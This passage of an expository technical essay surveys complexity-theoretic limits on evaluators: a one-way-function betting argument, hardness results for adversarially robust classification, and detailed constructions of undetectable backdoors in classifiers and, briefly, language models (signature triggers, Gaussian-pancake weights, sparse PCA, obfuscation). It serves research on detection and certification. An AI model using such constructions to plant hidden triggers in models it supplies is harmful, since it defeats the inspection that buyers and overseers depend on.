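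Liu and Pass found an equivalence for a task that looks even more modest, computing only the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a fixed polynomial number of steps. Under a prior that favours short programs, the shortest program that prints a string is its most probable explanation. For a random string of n bits, the guess "n" is almost always nearly right. But they proved that one-way functions exist exactly when, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets the exact length wrong for at least a 1/p(n) share of n-bit strings. One direction of the proof uses pseudorandom generators. Their outputs have short programs, consisting of the generator and its seed, while truly random strings almost never do, so an algorithm that computed the lengths correctly could tell the two apart.

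None of this conflicts with the success of machine learning. Goldberg and colleagues note that the impossibility results concern learners with guarantees for every function that an efficient program can compute, and practical systems are not known to offer such guarantees. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) shows, without any unproved assumption, that an efficient algorithm can predict the next bit of a sequence to any constant accuracy exactly when the sequence is efficiently compressible, block by block. The paper also constructs a single family of algorithms that succeeds on every source where some efficient predictor does, though these algorithms may be too slow to use. In principle, then, an evaluator has to worry about someone who already holds r, but not about another efficient predictor finding a pattern in the same data that the evaluator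 could never find.

### Turning a wrong posterior into a loss

A bettor can make money from this gap. It picks a one-to-one, one-way function f, draws two random strings r and s of the same length, and shows the evaluator s and y = f(r). They bet on a bit b, which is 1 if r has an odd number of ones in the positions where s has a one, and 0 otherwise. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that, for any one-way f, no efficient algorithm given y and s can guess b with a probability more than negligibly above 1/2. Betting on a single bit of r might not work, because a one-way function can still reveal the first half of its input.

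If an algorithm guessed b correctly for 90% of the strings s, for example, we could use it to recover r one bit at a time. To find the seventh bit, we would run it on a random s and then on the same s with its seventh bit flipped. The correct answers differ exactly when the seventh bit of r is 1, and both guesses are correct at least 80% of the time, so a majority vote over many random choices of s reliably gives the correct bit. Goldreich and Levin extended the argument to algorithms that guess only slightly better than chance.

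The bet goes like this:

1. The evaluator posts a price p for a ticket that pays 1 if b = 1, and 1 − p for a ticket that pays 1 if b = 0. It does so before the bettor chooses, so the choice can't give the answer away.
2. The bettor, who knows r, buys the winning ticket.
3. The evaluator pays out 1 and loses 1 minus the price of that ticket.

An evaluator that charges 0.5 for each ticket loses 0.5 on every bet, or 500 over a thousand bets. No efficient pricing rule does meaningfully better. Suppose an efficient rule charged 0.5 + α on average for the winning ticket. Then anyone could guess b by running the rule and announcing 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and the guess would be right with probability 0.5 + α. By Goldreich and Levin's theorem, α can be at most negligible.

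An exact Bayesian would price the winning ticket at 1 and lose nothing, because f is one-to-one and so y and s determine b. The exact Bayesian's guarantee covers this bettor because r is a function of the evidence. The whole loss comes from the difference between the evaluator's price and the exact posterior.

### Who sets the questions

The bettor needs very little computing power, because it only has to compute f once and remember r. The optimizer in the earlier factoring example had to factor a 617-digit number because a third party had destroyed the primes, but a bettor that chooses the primes itself only has to multiply them. The evaluator could have a thousand times the bettor's computing power, or even n³ times, and still lose once n is large enough.

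The bettor does need control over the question. Impagliazzo and Levin, adapting a remark from earlier work, distinguish between generating problems that are hard for someone else and generating problems that are hard for oneself. The betting argument uses the first kind, so the optimizer must draw r before anyone sees f(r). A laboratory that measures molecules from soil samples has no such opponent, and no theorem shows that the questions it encounters are hard. A laboratory that sets prices on whatever questions a stranger's program submits is more exposed, though these theorems do not show that questions about molecules can hide an r. The argument also requires the evaluator to trade at its posted prices, so an evaluator that refuses bets of this kind loses nothing on them.

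The argument is also asymptotic, so it does not settle whether 256 bits would already defeat a particular evaluator.

The argument also depends on the existence of one-way functions. Nobody has ruled out Pessiland, Impagliazzo's name for a world in which NP problems are hard on typical instances but one-way functions don't exist. In Pessiland, an efficient evaluator could approximate the right posterior for typical outputs of any efficient process, and a bettor no stronger than the evaluator would lose its advantage. A much stronger bettor might keep its advantage, since it could draw a hard problem at random and use its extra time to find the answer.

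Evaluators would still not be safe in Pessiland, because optimizers could use universal extrapolation too. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure that records a set of items, such as known malicious web addresses, and sometimes wrongly reports that a new item belongs to the set. Hirahara and Nanashima's 2023 paper shows that, without one-way functions, a single efficient attack finds such an error in any filter that saves a non-trivial amount of space, even if the filter's code is secret. To stay ahead of the attacker, the designer would need an amount of computing time more than polynomial in the attacker's.

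## Robust classifiers that exist but cannot be learned efficiently

The bettor who knew r wrote the entire question. An attacker on an image classifier usually has less freedom, because it starts from an ordinary picture and may alter it only slightly. A classifier's *robust error* is the share of examples for which at least one permitted alteration produces a wrong answer. A robust classifier keeps this share small. By 2018 attackers were defeating most of the proposed ways to train one, and Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible explanations:

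1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
3. The data suffice, but the computation is intractable.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

If the third is right, adversarial examples resemble the factoring ticket, because the evaluator is short of computing time rather than information.

### Limits from geometry and from data

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) make the best case for the first explanation in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. They assume that an image comes from drawing d numbers from a normal distribution and passing them through a smooth function, which moves the image at most L times as far as the numbers move. In many dimensions, most of a normal distribution lies close to any surface that cuts it in half. So for every possible classifier, if no class covers more than half the images, over 80% of images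 lie within a distance 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. A typical image has a length of about √d, so this distance is tiny by comparison when d is large and the function is smooth.

Fawzi and colleagues then fitted such a model to the CIFAR-10 photographs. For a quarter of the images, the theory predicted that an alteration of at most 10% of the image's length would change any classifier's answer. An alteration of 0.02% was enough to change an ordinary network's answer, and 0.2% was enough for a network trained to resist attacks. The theorem therefore allows classifiers about fifty times as robust as the attack-trained network. Slight alterations to pictures also seldom seem to fool people. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if human vision really is robust, smooth models with very large d can't describe natural images.

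The data explanation has stronger support. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes centred on the points θ and −θ, whose d coordinates are about 1 in size. Each example is its class's centre plus normal noise, with a standard deviation in each coordinate that is a small multiple of d^(1/4). One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 1% error on unperturbed examples. The learner classifies new examples by the sign of their dot product with the labelled one. The slight agreements across all d coordinates add up to about d, which outweighs the combined noise.

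But most of the template is noise, which an attacker can exploit by shifting every coordinate by ε against the template. This changes the dot product by roughly ε × d × d^(1/4), which is more than d when d is large. Averaging n examples divides the template's noise by √n, so the attack stops working once n reaches about ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer examples. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which consists of 3,072 numbers, √d is about 55.

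Their experiments with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked versions of its examples, showed a similar gap. On CIFAR-10, the network resisted nearly every attack on its training images but only 47% of attacks on new ones, although it classified 87% of unaltered new images correctly.

### Exhaustive search needs little data

Bubeck and colleagues proved a limit on how much of the difficulty can come from a shortage of data. Suppose the learner has a list F of candidate classifiers, and at least one has a robust error of at most δ. The learner measures every candidate's robust error on the training examples and keeps the candidate with the lowest. Its true robust error will probably be at most δ + δ′ if the number of examples from each class is about

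n = 4(δ + δ′)/δ′² × ln|F|.

With 2^1000 candidates and δ = δ′ = 0.05, this is 160 × 693, or about 111,000. We can check that this is enough:

1. The good candidate has a true robust error of at most 5%. On 111,000 examples, its measured error will almost certainly be below 5.2%.
2. For a candidate whose true robust error is above 10%, the chance of a measured error below 5.2% is less than e^(−1,690).
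3. There are about e^693 candidates, so the chance that any bad one measures below 5.2% is less than e^(−990). The winner is almost certainly not a bad one.

Doubling the list of candidates requires only 111 more examples, but it doubles the work of searching the list. The full search covers about 10^301 candidates and, for each one, must try every permitted alteration of every example. Ordinary learning has a similar gap between data and computation. Servedio notes that an exponential-time algorithm can learn any polynomial-size Boolean circuit from polynomially many examples.

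Two papers from 2026 measure the richness of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, whatever alterations the attacker uses. Their learner draws random subsets of the training data, finds the classifier with the lowest robust error on each, and predicts by a vote of these classifiers.

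When some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, each voter is robust on its own subset, so a voter that errs on an altered training example must have a subset that leaves that example out. Only one subset in 2^r leaves out a given set of r examples. A class of VC dimension d produces too few patterns of errors to offset this, so few voters err on many examples. At most 60d examples can therefore be vulnerable when the learner trains without them, however large the training set is.

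The 2026 bound is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result. The bound covers the worst distribution for a given class, on which ordinary learning also needs many examples, whereas ordinary learning needs unusually few on their two-class task.

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) gave a closely related bound slightly earlier and also studied the computation required. For some classes, any learner that relies on a subroutine for finding the most robust classifier on a sample must call that subroutine at least 2^(d+1) − 1 times, no matter how much data it has. With d = 20, that is about two million calls, and each call may be intractable. For many natural classes, such as linear classifiers, the number of calls grows only in proportion to d.

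The voting method also lends some support to the fourth explanation. Adversarial training is a practical stand-in for a single call to the subroutine. Montasser recounts that for some classes of VC dimension 1, no learner that outputs a single member of the class can succeed, but a vote among members does. Practitioners may therefore have been using the wrong kind of algorithm.

All these bounds assume that the original label is still correct after the input is altered. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, prefer a definition in which the classifier must match the true rule at the altered input. Suppose the first two bits of every training example are equal, and the true rule is either "copy the first bit" or "copy the second". The two rules agree on every training example, so the evaluator can't learn which is true from any amount of data,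 but they disagree once one of those two bits is flipped. A faster computer would not help the evaluator here, because the information it needs is not in the data.

### A task hidden in a random subspace

Bubeck and colleagues used Michael Kearns's *statistical query model* to show that learners can't always shorten the exhaustive search. In this model, a learner submits a function that assigns each labelled example a number between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the whole distribution, with an error of up to τ. It never sees individual examples. A learner with real data could estimate T such averages from roughly T/τ² examples.

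Many standard methods fit the statistical query model, including gradient descent, which needs only the average slope of the error. Two exceptions are nearest-neighbour classification and solving systems of linear equations over finite fields. The latter efficiently handles a few problems that would take exponentially many statistical queries.

Bubeck and colleagues built the hard task in three steps:

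1. They constructed two distributions on a line that both imitate the normal distribution but lie almost entirely on separate sets of points. In a simple example, the first distribution takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each. The second takes 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, as a standard normal distribution does, and they first differ in the average fourth power. With more points, the distributions can match the first m moments of the normal, with a gap of about 1/√m between the two sets. A little blurring then makes them smooth.
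2. They chose a k-dimensional subspace at random from an enormous family of nearly perpendicular ones. Along each of its k directions, examples of one class follow the first distribution and examples of the other class follow the second. In all remaining directions, both classes are normal.
3. They added a coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other.

An ordinary learner only has to read the added coordinate. But an attacker that can shift this coordinate by ρ can erase the difference between the classes there, so a robust learner must find the subspace. Someone who knows the subspace can still separate the classes, which are about √(k/m) apart within it. If the learner does not know the subspace, almost any average it requests is nearly the same as for a normal distribution, so each query rules out only a tiny fraction of the possible subspaces.

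The resulting theorem has three parts. For any sizes M and ε, however large M and small ε, there is a classification task in d dimensions for which:

- a learner can find an accurate ordinary classifier in polynomial time;
- polynomially many examples determine a classifier that is robust to alterations of size M;
- a statistical-query learner needs exponentially many queries to become robust even to alterations of size ε, and exponentially precise answers don't help.

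The proof needs no hardness assumption, but it covers only statistical-query learners. The tolerated alterations are also small relative to the examples, since M stays fixed or grows very slowly while the examples have length about √d.

### Cryptographic versions

Six months later, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues removed both limitations in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018) by adding a hardness assumption. Their task is to distinguish random strings from the outputs of a pseudorandom generator with a key. Anyone who knows the key, a pair of prime numbers, can recognise the outputs. Without it, no efficient learner does meaningfully better than chance, provided it is hard to recognise squares modulo the product of two unknown primes. As before, adding a label bit makes ordinary learning easy.

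They also pointed out a possibility missing from the original list. If the generator has no key, a robust classifier still exists, because the outputs are so sparse among all strings that even heavily altered ones stay far from a typical random string. But no efficient program can compute that classifier's answers, even if we know exactly what the classifier is.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a gap in this construction. The key identifies only exact outputs, so to classify an altered string, its holder must try every set of changed bits. This is efficient only if the attacker changes a constant number of bits. They fixed this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a decoder can undo changes. They also replaced the generator with a pseudorandom function F, whose values look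 random to anyone without its key. An example of the first class is a 0 followed by an encoding of (x, F(x)), and an example of the second is a 1 followed by an encoding of (x, 1 − F(x)). The holder of the key can decode the string and check it, even after an attacker has changed an eighth of the bits. Once the attacker has erased the first bit, a learner without the key must predict F to classify the string. The repaired version assumes only that one-way functions exist.

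Gourdeau and colleagues give the simplest construction. They start from any problem that is hard to learn from random examples, repeat each bit of the input 2k + 1 times, where k is the number of bits an attacker may flip, and append the label. With k = 1, the input 101 becomes 111000111 plus a label bit. The attacker can make the label bit useless but can't change the majority in any block, so the blocks still determine the correct label. A robust learner must recover the label from the blocks, which means solving the original problem.

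This reduction uses no additional examples, so it also applies to hardness results that limit the learner's data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) derives such results from NP-hardness alone, for some learning problems where the learner must use little data as well as little time. Gourdeau and colleagues' construction turns these problems into robust learning problems that are hard in the same sense, without any cryptographic assumption.

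### Refusing to answer

An evaluator that can't classify an altered input might still notice that something is wrong and refuse to answer. This seems easier, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that it isn't much easier if computing time is unlimited. A detector is robust at distance ε if it labels the original example correctly and, for every alteration up to size ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Such a detector yields a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

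1. Run the detector, and if it gives a label, use it.
2. If it rejects the input, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use that label.

The original example lies within ε/2 of the altered one, so the search always finds a point. Any point it finds lies within ε of the original, so the detector labels it correctly. The search may take exponential time but needs no extra training data. A similar construction works in the other direction.

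Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. One detector was claimed to achieve 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at distance 2.9. That would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at distance 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier far better than any known. Stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

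Because the search is slow, the theorem doesn't show that detection is computationally hard whenever classification is. For the tasks with a label bit, however, a direct argument shows that robust detection is hard. Running a robust detector on the same string twice, once with each value of the label bit, reveals the correct label. One version is the unaltered example, which the detector labels correctly, and it either labels the other version correctly or rejects it. Any label it gives is therefore correct, so an efficient detector would solve the hard problem underlying the task.

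### Images and text

All of these tasks pair a fragile clue that is easy to learn with a robust one that is, in effect, encrypted. No one knows whether natural images have this structure. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether hardness can be proved for natural distributions, and note that researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly says that cryptographic lower bounds in general show that expressive classes of networks can contain hard prediction problems, but not that practical networks are unlearnable.

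Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that images are like this. Suppose a robust classifier exists for some task, but a single efficient attacker can reduce every efficiently learned classifier to chance. Applying that attacker to examples from each class produces two distributions that are far apart, since the robust classifier separates them, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish them. Any such pair yields a one-way function. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if photographs could be used to build cryptography, so they favour the fourth explanation for natural tasks.

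This argument is limited because it requires one attacker that works against all learners and reduces their accuracy to chance. Real attackers tailor their alterations to a specific network, and 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is well above the 10% that guessing would give. Image classification could be hard in some weaker sense without producing a one-way function. The attacker's computing limits also matter, since a harmful alteration does no damage if nobody can find it.

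Human vision is good evidence that an efficient robust classifier exists, but weaker evidence that a learner could find one quickly from a training set, because evolution had done part of the search.

Either a shortage of data or a shortage of computation would produce the overfitting that Schmidt and colleagues observed. Tramèr takes it as a sign that data, not computing power, is the bottleneck, but a learner could also overfit the subspace task, where examples lie far apart. It could memorise a small region around each training example and resist every small alteration there, yet still have to guess on new examples once the attacker had erased the added coordinate.

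Text is harder to fit into this framework because the relevant alterations are rewordings that preserve meaning, and nobody can list them. Even Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound applies only when the learner knows which alterations the attacker may make. Someone attacking a language model also often writes the whole input, so they can include an encrypted message or a puzzle directly, as the bettor did. As with the bets, the evaluator can protect itself by refusing to reward what it can't decipher.

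## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Evaluators often buy a classifier instead of training their own, as they did in the robust-learning problems above. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could build in a hidden mechanism and then sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling each customer which digits of an application to change so that the model approves it. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications, but it learns little about rare inputs that way. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under hardness assumptions, a company can plant such a mechanism so that no efficient test finds it, even when the task is easy to learn.

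### Definitions

A *backdoor* consists of two efficient algorithms. One trains a classifier and produces a secret key. The other takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ that is within a fixed distance of x but gets the opposite label.

A backdoor is undetectable relative to a particular honest training procedure. Honest and dishonest training both use random numbers, so each produces a distribution of classifiers, and the backdoor is undetectable if these two distributions are computationally indistinguishable. *Black-box undetectability* requires this for distinguishers that can only query the classifier, and *white-box undetectability* requires it even for those with access to its weights. Either way, the backdoored classifier must be almost exactly as accurate as an honestly trained one, or measuring accuracy would expose it.

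Suppose an observer can choose inputs and obtain their altered versions. The backdoor is *non-replicable* if this access makes the observer at most negligibly more likely to produce a new adversarial example than someone without it. The definition makes this comparison because the classifier may also have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find.

### A signature hidden in the input

In the crudest backdoor, the company adds a rule that approves any application whose low-order digits match a password. Queries would almost never reveal the rule, but anyone who reads the code or studies a few doctored applications learns the password.

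A digital signature scheme prevents the copying. Anyone with the secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check it. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message, even when given signatures on many messages of its choice. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

Goldwasser and colleagues split the input into a main part w, a single bit y and a block σ of n bits. The backdoored classifier outputs y if σ is a valid signature of w and y together, and otherwise gives the original classifier's answer. Someone with the signing key can therefore get either answer by setting y to it, signing w and y, and writing the signature into σ, which changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

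The original and backdoored classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding a difference requires forging a signature. This makes the backdoor black-box undetectable. Reading the code doesn't help find such an input, because the code contains only the public verification key. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because each new doctored input needs a new signature.

The construction works for any classifier, and further training does not necessarily remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a company can rebuild any network as three copies that decide by majority vote. Changing a single weight affects only one copy and never changes the vote, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

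But the backdoor is not white-box undetectable. Someone who reads the code can see a signature check that a loan model doesn't need, though they can't use the backdoor.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

To survive white-box inspection, the company must deliver a model that looks like the product of honest training. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for *random Fourier features*, a learning method in which most of the network is random. The network computes m features of an input x,

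φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where each gᵢ is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers and each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training fits only the output weights wᵢ, and the classifier's answer is the sign of Σ wᵢφᵢ(x).

A dishonest company picks a secret vector s and draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which every product gᵢ·s is very close to a half-integer such as 3½ or −12½. It does everything else honestly. To use the backdoor, it adds s to the input. This moves the angle in every cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses the sign of every feature. The weighted sum of the features therefore changes sign, and so does the answer, unless the sum was extremely close to zero.

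Cryptographers call these vectors "Gaussian pancakes" because they lie in thin parallel layers. With 100 inputs, s has a length of 20, so the layers are 1/20 apart, while the vectors spread over several units in every direction. A plot of the vectors' positions along the direction of s shows the layers, but along a direction a few degrees away they blur into an ordinary bell curve. The number of directions to try grows exponentially with d.

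Distinguishing pancakes from normal vectors is a variant of the *Continuous Learning With Errors* problem. The solver receives many random normal vectors, each with a number between 0 and 1, and must decide whether the numbers are also random or were computed from the vectors. In the second case, each number is produced by measuring how far its vector extends in a secret direction, multiplying by a large constant, adding a small error and dropping the whole-number part. Joan Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient algorithm for this problem would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Anthropic has since found a quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure, but according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings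 on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices.

The proof of white-box undetectability is a short reduction:

1. Suppose an efficient test can tell backdoored networks from honest ones.
2. Take a list of vectors that are either normal or pancakes. Use them as the gᵢ, draw the bᵢ and fit the output weights to the training data in the usual way.
3. If the vectors are normal, the result is an honest network. If they are pancakes, it is a backdoored one.
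4. Running the test on the network therefore reveals which kind of vectors they were, which contradicts the hardness assumption.

The proof works for any training data and any efficient method of fitting the output weights. The bank could dictate both, and even demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the algorithm exactly, and still receive a backdoored network. To prevent this, the bank would also have to control the random numbers, either by supplying them or by having several parties generate them jointly. That is feasible if the company only rents out computing power, but much harder if the bank is paying for its expertise. Control over the random numbers also matters to the company. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only falsify training labels cannot install a backdoor this hard to reconstruct.

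The company can make the alteration less conspicuous by limiting s to a few coordinates. With a million inputs, s might affect only 100 of them. The hard problem then effectively has 100 dimensions instead of a million, so making the alteration smaller also makes the backdoor less secure. This backdoor is also easy to copy, because subtracting an original input from its altered version gives s.

### Networks of random ReLUs

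Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a network of random ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The classifier averages max(0, gᵢ·x) over m random vectors gᵢ and compares the average with a threshold. The dishonest company draws these vectors from a distribution whose variance is 1 in every direction except a secret one, s, where it is 1 + θ. Only a few coordinates of s are non-zero. Adding a multiple of s to an input raises the average and can push it above the threshold, but this backdoor can't push an average from above the threshold to below it.

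Detecting the extra variance is the *sparse PCA* problem. PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the directions in which data vary most. The problem is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among n people know each other. Someone may then have secretly picked k of them and introduced them all to one another. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can detect whether this happened if k is far below √n. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) notes that decades of effort have produced no such algorithm.

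Both white-box constructions involve networks with a single layer of random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse PCA to plant backdoors in ordinary trained image classifiers. The weights of a trained network don't come from any known distribution, so it is unclear what a clean network should look like. Choudhary and colleagues therefore add random noise to the weights and compare the backdoored network with a clean one with the same kind of noise. On the CIFAR-10 photographs their trigger succeeded more than 93% of the time, and across all their experiments three published detectors did only slightly better than guessing.

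The choice of comparison is the weak point, because honest suppliers rarely add noise to finished weights, so the noise might arouse suspicion. The backdoored networks were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could notice the drop.

### What the key is worth

A hidden key is useful only if it lets its holder do something that others can't. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that the Fourier backdoor's key doesn't do this, because someone without it can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key holder can.

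A rough calculation makes this plausible. Changing a single coordinate of the input by 1 shifts the angle in each cosine by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one full turn. This randomizes the features, so their weighted sum should be about equally likely to be positive or negative. Anyone who tries a few coordinates will probably find one that flips the answer. In the example with 100 inputs, the key holder makes a much larger change, of length 20.

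Christ and Gunn's observation does not contradict the theorem. But an attack that needs no key must succeed about equally often on honest and backdoored networks, because otherwise running it would be an efficient test for the backdoor. So honest Fourier networks are fragile too, at distances shorter than the length of the key. This is awkward because Goldwasser and colleagues had presented the backdoor's alterations as far smaller than those that natural adversarial examples require.

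The ReLU network has a related weakness. For a typical input, the average of its honest features is about 0.4 times the input's length, so adding a long vector in almost any direction raises the average. With θ = 1, an input of length 1 and an added vector of length 2, the key holder raises the average from 0.4 to about 1.2, but a random vector of the same length still raises it to about 0.9.

The signature backdoor does not have this problem. If the original classifier has no adversarial examples, the backdoored one has them next to every input, and only the key holder can find them. But this backdoor does not hide the signature check from someone reading the code.

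### Hiding the check by obfuscation

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) construct such a backdoor using *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles a program without changing what it computes. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers have known since 2021 how to build such a procedure from well-studied hardness assumptions.

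This guarantee doesn't apply directly, because a clean program and a backdoored one compute different functions. Kalavasis and colleagues bridge the gap with a pseudorandom generator G that stretches λ bits into 2λ bits. They store a string r of 2λ bits in the program, which obeys the trigger only if the input contains a valid signature and also a string that G maps to r. The argument then runs as follows:

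1. In the backdoored program, r is G's output on a secret seed, so the key holder can supply the required string.
2. Replace r with a truly random string. No efficient algorithm can notice the change, because G is secure.
3. G has at most 2^λ outputs, out of 2^(2λ) possible strings, so a random r is almost certainly not one of them. No input can then set off the trigger, and the program computes the same function as the clean one.
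4. After scrambling, this program is indistinguishable from the clean one. By step 2, so is the backdoored program.

A simpler plan would hide a logic puzzle in the program and open the backdoor to anyone who supplies the solution. As with the bet, NP-hardness would not be enough. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that the backdoor must go undetected by every efficient test, including one with the solution to this puzzle built in.

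The backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, and the construction works with any training procedure that ends with obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues also give a version for language models, in which the trigger is a message hidden in the wording of the prompt. This version assumes that a method for hiding such messages exists, and it is not designed to be non-replicable.

These backdoors are undetectable only if honest companies obfuscate their models too, by converting each trained network into a logic circuit, scrambling the circuit and converting it back into a network. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have a motive to do this, since it would let them publish a model without revealing trade secrets. Bogdanov and colleagues object that known obfuscation methods are far too inefficient for practical use and that the honest models are contrived. Kalavasis and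 colleagues themselves call their constructions purely theoretical. For now, a buyer could reasonably reject any network obfuscated in this way.

### Certifying that a model is robust

Suppose a training procedure produces perfectly robust classifiers, and an undetectable backdoor exists for that procedure. A backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example close to every input, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish that classifier from a robust one.

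Undetectable backdoors rule out an efficient program that reliably certifies robustness by examining the classifier. If it approved 90% of the honest classifiers and 10% of the backdoored ones, it would distinguish them with an advantage of 80 percentage points, so the backdoors would be detectable. A certifier that never approves a fragile classifier has only a negligible probability of approving a robust one. Better training methods wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes that honest training is perfect.

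How much this rules out depends on the type of backdoor. For signature backdoors, it applies to every robust classifier, but only to certifiers with black-box access. For obfuscation backdoors, it also applies to certifiers with access to all the weights, provided that honest suppliers obfuscate their models. The Fourier construction is not an example, because its honest networks are not robust at the relevant distance. It does show a gap in one existing approach, which certifies that the output layer tolerates small changes in the features. Such a certificate does not cover adding s to the input, which reverses every feature at once.

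These results also concern only alterations as large as the backdoor needs. A certifier could still vouch for a classifier's robustness to smaller ones.

### A prior that the weights cannot move

Suppose the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that the company planted a backdoor, and it receives a Fourier network with 100 inputs and 1,000 features. In principle, the weights settle the question. If the vectors gᵢ are honest, a given candidate for s has a chance of about 10^(−1,699) of bringing all 1,000 products within 0.01 of a half-integer. Allowing a million possible values for each of its 100 coordinates gives 10^600 candidates, so it is practically impossible for any of them to fit by luck. An exact Bayesian would in effect check them all and arrive at a probability very close to 0 or 1. (Bogdanov and colleagues construct a different kind of backdoor, for which even this unlimited search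 would reveal almost nothing.)

The bank can only run efficient tests. Suppose a test raises an alarm with probability q on honest networks and q + ν on backdoored ones. After an alarm, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a backdoor as

0.1(q + ν) / (q + 0.1ν).

If q is 1/2 and ν is one in a million, an alarm raises the bank's probability of a backdoor from 10% to 10.00002%. If the test never raised an alarm on an honest network, an alarm would raise the probability to 100%, but the chance of an alarm would be negligible. Averaged over both possible results, the test moves the bank's probability by 0.18ν, which is negligible because ν must be.

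Instead of such tests, the bank might use a program that reads the weights and outputs the probability that the network has a backdoor. This would do no better, because a program that gave noticeably higher probabilities to backdoored networks could itself serve as a test. The pricing rules in the bet were limited for the same reason.

So the bank's best estimate of the chance of a backdoor stays at about 10% for every network of this kind. The estimate is well calibrated, since one in ten of these networks has a backdoor, but the company knows which ones do.

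Backdoors based on sparse PCA are less fully protected from detection. The assumption that Choudhary and colleagues use implies only that a test's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, perhaps slowly. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) states the planted clique conjecture in a form that allows an advantage of up to 1/3. A test with that advantage might raise an alarm on two-thirds of backdoored networks and one-third of clean ones. An alarm would then raise the bank's estimate of the probability of a backdoor from 10% to 18%.

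Evidence from outside the weights can still change the bank's mind. The company may have a record of fraud, or may be able to prove that its random numbers came from a public source. The bank may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding out whether there was one.

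## Guarantees against a chosen class of tests

The bank's estimate of a 10% chance of a backdoor is wrong about every individual network but right on average. Researchers working on fair prediction have extended this property. An evaluator with limited computing power can choose a class of tests in advance and adjust its probabilities until no test in the class distinguishes them from correct ones, even though it can't be right about everything.

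### Calibration in every listed group

An evaluator is *calibrated* if 60% of the options it scores at 60% turn out well, and likewise for every other score. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) illustrates why this is useful. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one means a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would carry an umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. Someone with only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule, and their average loss will be the same as if the forecasts were the true chances.

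But an evaluator can be calibrated just by giving every option the average success rate. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population in which half the members are certain to have a good outcome and half are certain not to. A score of 50% for everyone is calibrated, even if a simple feature separates the two halves.

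Their remedy is to list a collection of groups, which may overlap, and make demands on the scores within each one:

- *Multiaccuracy* requires that in every listed group, the average score is within α of the average true probability.
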